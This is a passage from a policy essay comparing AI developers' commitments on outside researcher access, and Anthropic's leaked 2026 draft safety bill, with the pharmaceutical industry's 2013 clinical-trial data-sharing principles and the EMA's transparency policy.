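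The SAFE and MONITOR proposals appeared in the same week in early December, so if the companies hoped to calm Congress, they had not yet succeeded. Hashim and colleagues note that only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. However, Democrats take control of Congress in January, and if that makes a federal law more likely, developers will have a stronger motive to pre-empt it than they had in September.

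AI developers do not seem to have jointly promised access to independent researchers. At the White House in 2023, leading developers promised outside testing and ways for third parties to report flaws. At the Seoul summit in 2024, they agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Neither commitment created a common procedure for researchers to apply to study a model, whereas a right to apply was central to the drug industry's 2013 principles.

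A likely reason is that no regulator had proposed such a procedure. The EMA's draft policy would have let researchers request patient-level data from the agency, so the drug associations offered a version companies could control. AI developers have offered audits, which American lawmakers have also proposed.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the drug industry's memo

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing some congressional offices its own bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026) compares it unfavourably with the original FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them.

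Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The payment rule doesn't solve this, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even without a bonus for a good result.

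The draft also made it difficult to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide the matter afresh and weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

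Like the original FRONTIER Act, the draft would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Unlike that act, it would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop. Hashim did think it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its terms on companies' security and on models that escape their developer's control.

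Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants in law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz accepted that a company might circulate less than its ideal bill, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had offered this text as a starting point. That concern seems fair, because lawmakers rarely adopt a stricter rule than the one a company has said it would accept.

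Like the drug industry's leaked memo of July 2013, Anthropic's draft showed people outside the negotiations that an apparently cooperative party was privately trying to limit other rules. EFPIA wanted to remove a line in a European law saying that CSRs are not generally confidential. The draft would have displaced three state laws, although it would have replaced Illinois's audits with evaluations of its own.

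The differences are at least as important. EFPIA planned to have patient groups voice the industry's concerns, whereas Anthropic made its case to lawmakers in its own name and had openly advocated the main ideas since June. The memo also set out the position of a whole industry, which was offering voluntary commitments instead of a rule. Anthropic was a single company asking for a binding law, so its draft was not pre-emptive in the way the 2013 principles were.

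But a weak law can serve the same purpose as a voluntary promise if it replaces stronger laws and is hard to change. It is unclear whether Anthropic wanted such a law. Hashim describes the company as trying to protect itself after an unpredictable administration had targeted it. A company in that position might reasonably want a court to approve any order against it, even if it was willing to accept oversight in general.

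### How a model differs from a trial's records

The EMA held drug companies' clinical study reports, but most governments do not hold frontier models, and it would be reckless for them to publish one if they did. Developers therefore have less reason to share voluntarily, because those that wait are unlikely to lose control of their models. Still, many drug companies offered their electronic patient-level datasets, which the EMA did not hold either.

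The closest AI equivalent of a CSR is a detailed safety report, and developers that sign the EU's code must send one to the AI Office for each of their most powerful models. The EU law on access to documents, which the two Copenhagen researchers used against the EMA, also applies to the Commission. Officials could refuse a request on commercial or security grounds, and the AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets. But if someone successfully challenged a refusal, developers would be in much the same position as drug companies after 2010, with a stronger motive to publish fuller reports themselves.

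The dangers of release are also different. Releasing patient-level data mainly endangers patients' privacy, and companies had ways to reduce that risk. A frontier model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, particularly if its safeguards have been removed, as safety researchers often need. If someone copies its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), the developer can't get them back. These dangers weaken the motive to share. They also give developers a respectable reason to refuse, which outsiders can't easily check, much as privacy did for drug companies.

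However, most research doesn't require a copy of the model. Researchers can send it questions over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers, just as Yale's applicants analysed trials without downloading the data. This costs a developer less than preparing trial data costs a drug company, because there are no patients' details to remove. Some companies, such as DeepSeek, publish their weights anyway. Researchers can then study the model without permission, although they can't see the company's own safety tests.

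A drug company can't repair a medicine that turns out to be dangerous. It can only change the label, restrict its use or stop selling it. An AI developer can often add a safeguard or retrain the model, so it may benefit when outsiders find a flaw. Developers therefore have more reason to give some researchers access, which helps explain why Anthropic paid testers to defeat its safeguards.

But a finding about a product in use can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Duball cites Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. A developer may therefore welcome reports of a technical weakness that it can fix within days, yet resist research into how months of conversation affect vulnerable users. The latter is much closer to what outsiders wanted from drug companies.

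Drug companies could share old trial data with little competitive harm, because patents protected many of their medicines and the 2013 principles let them refuse requests from competitors. An AI company's rivals can learn from a current model by training their own systems on its answers, and deeper access might reveal how the developer built it. These risks weaken the motive to share, but companies can still grant access on agreed terms. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety and published the results.

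Developers also replace their models quickly. If access and analysis took as long as they do for trial data, a study might appear after the developer had withdrawn the model, and the developer could reasonably reply that the findings were out of date. Slow access to current models is therefore less useful to researchers, and a developer gains less credit for granting it.

Rapid replacement strengthens the motive to open retired models. They bring in little or no money, and the developer already sells something better, so it would lose little by opening them. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of models it had publicly released, which would make possible an archive where researchers could study how a dangerous behaviour changed from one version to the next. But opening only retired models would be like sharing data only on drugs that nobody takes any more, whereas many of the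 old trials that drug companies shared concerned medicines that doctors were still prescribing.
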